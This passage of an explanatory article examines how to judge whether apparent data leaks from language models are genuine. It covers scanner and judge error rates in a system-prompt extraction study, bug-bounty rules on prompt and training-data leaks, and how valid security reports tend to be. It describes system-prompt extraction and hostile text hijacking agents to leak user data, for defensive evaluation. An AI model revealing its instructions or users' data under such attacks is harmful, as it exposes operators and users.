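Each study also looked where genuine leaks were likely to be. Carlini and colleagues picked the passages that seemed most memorized, and Nasr and colleagues used an attack that extracted raw web text. Every gap that Copilot filled had once held a credential, and every model in the last row had a real prompt to reveal. Other procedures can give very different results. Luo and colleagues, for example, found 0.28% when they asked for lists of phone numbers.

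### What automated scanners count as a leak

Red teams often use programs such as garak, promptfoo and PyRIT, which send a model many attack prompts and score the replies automatically. Depending on the test and its settings, the program may look for a pattern, such as the format of an access key, or a known string, such as a planted password. It may also use a second language model, usually called a judge, to check whether the reply contains a leak.

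A pattern match accepts most invented keys, because they usually have the right format. Finding a known string in the reply is much better evidence of a leak, provided the model couldn't have guessed the string. One of garak's tests blanks out a name in a passage from a book and looks for that name in the reply, but a model may be able to work out the name from the rest of the passage. A judge can recognize leaks in unexpected forms, but if it sees only the reply, it has to rely on how plausible the secret looks, and invented secrets often look plausible.

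Checks for known text also miss real leaks. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with system prompts. They gave four models 212 known prompts and tried to extract each one with 44 different requests. They labeled 500 of the replies by hand, counting a reply as a leak if it revealed the main contents of the prompt in any form. In one example, the model translates its English prompt into Chinese, so the reply shares almost no text with the original.

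The text check they tested is called Rouge-L. In its usual form it is

Rouge-L = 2 × length of the longest common subsequence / (words in the reply + words in the prompt)

A perfect copy scores 1. Unlike the share of the prompt that leaked, this score falls when the model adds text of its own. A 200-word reply that contains a complete copy of a 100-word prompt scores only 0.67, so a scanner that requires 0.9 would miss the leak.

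The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Dong and colleagues also combined the two checks. They accepted any reply with a Rouge-L score above 0.46 as a leak, and otherwise accepted the judge's verdict only for particular kinds of leak, such as translations. The counts below follow from the precision, recall and number of errors they report.

| Check | Leaks missed, out of 150 | Non-leaks accepted, out of 350 |
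|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L of 0.9 | 95 (63%) | 0 |
| Rouge-L of 0.46 | 31 (21%) | 0 |
| Judge alone | 10 (7%) | 17 (5%) |
| Combination | 7 (5%) | 1 (0.3%) |

The judge finds most of the leaks that the strict text check misses, but its 5% false-positive rate becomes a problem when leaks are rare. In this sample, 30% of the replies were leaks, and the judge's precision was 89%. If only 1% were leaks, its precision would be about 16%. The text checks flagged none of the 350 non-leaks, but with a sample of that size, their actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

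These error rates are probably somewhat too low. The threshold of 0.46 made the fewest errors on the same 500 replies, so it may do a little worse on new ones. The correct labels were also partly a matter of judgment, since the two people who assigned them initially disagreed on 36 replies, more than four times the number of errors the combined check made.

More importantly, the researchers had the original prompts. A developer scanning their own chatbot also has the original prompt, but an outsider doesn't, so they can't use Rouge-L. The judge's 5% doesn't apply to outsiders either, because a judge that can't see the original can't recognize a well-written invention.

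A scanner can also miss leaks if it sends each request only once. For each combination of prompt and request, Dong and colleagues collected one reply in which the model always picked the most likely token and 16 in which it picked tokens with some randomness. With GPT-4o, now an old model, about 3,460 combinations leaked at least once. Roughly half leaked only in the random replies, so a scanner with randomness switched off would have missed them.

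### What bug-bounty programs accept

Bug-bounty programs publish rules about which reports they will consider, and these rules partly determine which apparent leaks are checked by someone with access to the logs. The four programs below all exclude hallucinations in some form, but they differ in how they treat system prompts and training data. The OpenAI rules are from its security program as of July 2024, and the criteria in Google (2023) are from October of that year. Microsoft last revised its *Copilot Bounty Program* in April 2026, and Anthropic opened its program to the public in May 2026.

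| Program | Hallucinated output | System prompts | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Out of scope | Out of scope as model output, unless there is a verifiable security impact | Possible rewards for academic research, in very limited cases |
| Google, October 2023 | Out of scope | In scope only if the prompt contains sensitive information | In scope only if the data is sensitive and not public |
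| Microsoft, April 2026 | No award for pretended code execution | Typically no award | Awards depend on severity |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Out of scope | Presumably out of scope, as model output | Presumably out of scope, as model output |

OpenAI's rules exclude getting the model to "pretend to give you answers to secrets". This is sensible if the secrets are invented, but a reviewer first has to know that they are. The rules make an exception for a verifiable security impact, but this doesn't help much with a stranger's data, because an outsider usually can't verify it. OpenAI's separate policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, also excludes hallucinations.

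A newer program does accept some leaks in a model's own output. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems that covers replies containing proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. It also covers attacks in which hostile text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's data, but only if the attack works at least half the time. A reviewer can check this quickly, since an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. OpenAI doesn't state this requirement for the other categories, and it would be a bad rule for mix-ups between users, which may affect one request in thousands.

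In December 2024, Microsoft listed attacks that "supposedly leak the system/meta prompt" as a kind of model hallucination. Its current rules, like those for a Microsoft 365 Copilot event in February and March 2026, exclude attempts to leak the prompt without calling the results hallucinations. The newer wording is better because a reviewer can reject a report without deciding whether the prompt is real, but the reporter can't tell from a rejection whether it was.

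A few bounty programs pay for system prompts. One of them, 0din, lists $100 for extracting a system prompt, but marks this as not applicable for several models, including Amazon's Nova and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The most precise rules for training data are in the severity guide that Microsoft used in November 2024. It describes an attacker who produces a sufficiently accurate copy of a training record that "would not have been possible without access to the model". That condition rules out lucky guesses, as a matched comparison is meant to. The guide rates reconstructing training records or extracting other users' input as "important" if the data is confidential and "low" if it is public. The Copilot program pays up to $4,000 for important findings about training data and nothing for low ones.

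According to SecurityWeek, Google followed its 2023 criteria with a separate reward program for AI products in October 2025, which pays up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data exfiltration.

Microsoft also asks reporters for the conversation ID, which they can get by typing a short command in the chat. A red team that finds an apparent leak should save the time of the reply and, if the application provides one, the conversation ID.

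### How often bug reports are valid

Some companies and projects publish validity rates for vulnerability reports in general, but not for leaks. The most relevant rate comes from Google's AI bug bounty program. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, count more than 140 reports about generative AI products in the program's first year. About one in six led the product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's wider bounty program.

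That makes about 23 reports, and it isn't clear how many of them concerned leaks. A change is also an imperfect sign that a report was right, because a product team might block a prompt that only produced invented data, or leave a real but harmless leak unfixed.

Brown and Jaycox explain that reports about AI are hard to assess because staff sometimes can't reproduce the problem, even from a well-written report with a clear video. They then can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behavior occurs about once in a hundred attempts.

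curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In *Death by a thousand slops*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (July 2025), estimated that about 20% of the security reports submitted to the project that year were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written with AI. Only about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Obvious AI slop therefore made up only about a fifth of the invalid reports, although Stenberg suspected that AI had written some of the others too.

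The reports then improved quickly. The project shut down its bounty because of the poor submissions, and in March 2026 it went back to receiving reports through the platform HackerOne. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) states that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16% by April, even though nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. According to Stenberg's weekly update, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, curl received seven reports that week and confirmed one. Some recent mistaken reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation as vulnerabilities.

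In November 2026, a scanning service from Anthropic sent curl's developers 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the developers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Another 3 weren't bugs, and one report was completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

The service was right 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% of the time if any real problem does. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability. Rates for leaks would also depend on the definition. A red team that extracts ten authentic system prompts, one of which contains a password, could report a rate of 100% if every authentic prompt counts as a leak, or 10% if only the one with the password does.

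Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, but we can't assume the same of leak reports. curl's source code is public, and AI tools now often supply a small program that triggers the reported fault, so the developers can run it to check the report. Someone who gets a password out of another company's chatbot has nothing similar to run. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes about code it can test but still have no way to find out whether that password exists.

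### Which leaks become public

Known cases are a poor sample of all reported leaks, and it isn't obvious whether they overstate or understate the share that are real. A false leak can spread widely if it is striking enough, as ChatGPT's supposedly secret Windows keys did. But researchers have more reason to publish successful extractions than failed ones. People who write about their own findings may also stop checking once the output looks convincing.

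Real leaks can go uncounted when reviewers close the reports as hallucinations or as impossible to reproduce. The ChatGPT report that OpenAI reopened shows that a closed report can concern a real fault, though OpenAI didn't confirm that the data was real. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar reports stayed closed. Most of them may well have been hallucinations, but a report's closure is evidence of that only if someone compared the output with the records.

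Confidentiality rules keep other cases out of the public record. Under OpenAI's July 2024 rules, reporters must keep the details secret until the company authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Uzonyi writes that at one point OpenAI allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. Google also pays only if reporters give it reasonable notice before publishing, but Brown and Jaycox summarize its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence".

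The same OpenAI rules require anyone who comes across other people's data to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. Reporters should follow this rule because it protects the person whose data leaked. But if a reviewer wrongly closes the report, the reporter may have nothing to compare with an original that turns up later. The only evidence may then be the company's logs and its copy of the report.

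A short calculation shows how much these effects could matter:

odds that a public case is genuine = odds that any reported case is genuine × (chance that a genuine case becomes public / chance that an invented one does)

Suppose 10% of all reported leaks are genuine. If genuine leaks are four times as likely as invented ones to become public, about 31% of public cases will be genuine. If they are only a quarter as likely, about 3% will be. Nobody can estimate the true rate from public cases without knowing how likely each kind of leak is to become public.

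Since October 26, 2026, the curl project has partly avoided this problem by asking people to submit reports of low and medium severity publicly, so anyone can count how many it confirms. An AI company couldn't do this with reports that may contain a stranger's medical records, but it could publish how many reports of leaked data it received, how many it confirmed or refuted from its own records, and how many it couldn't resolve.
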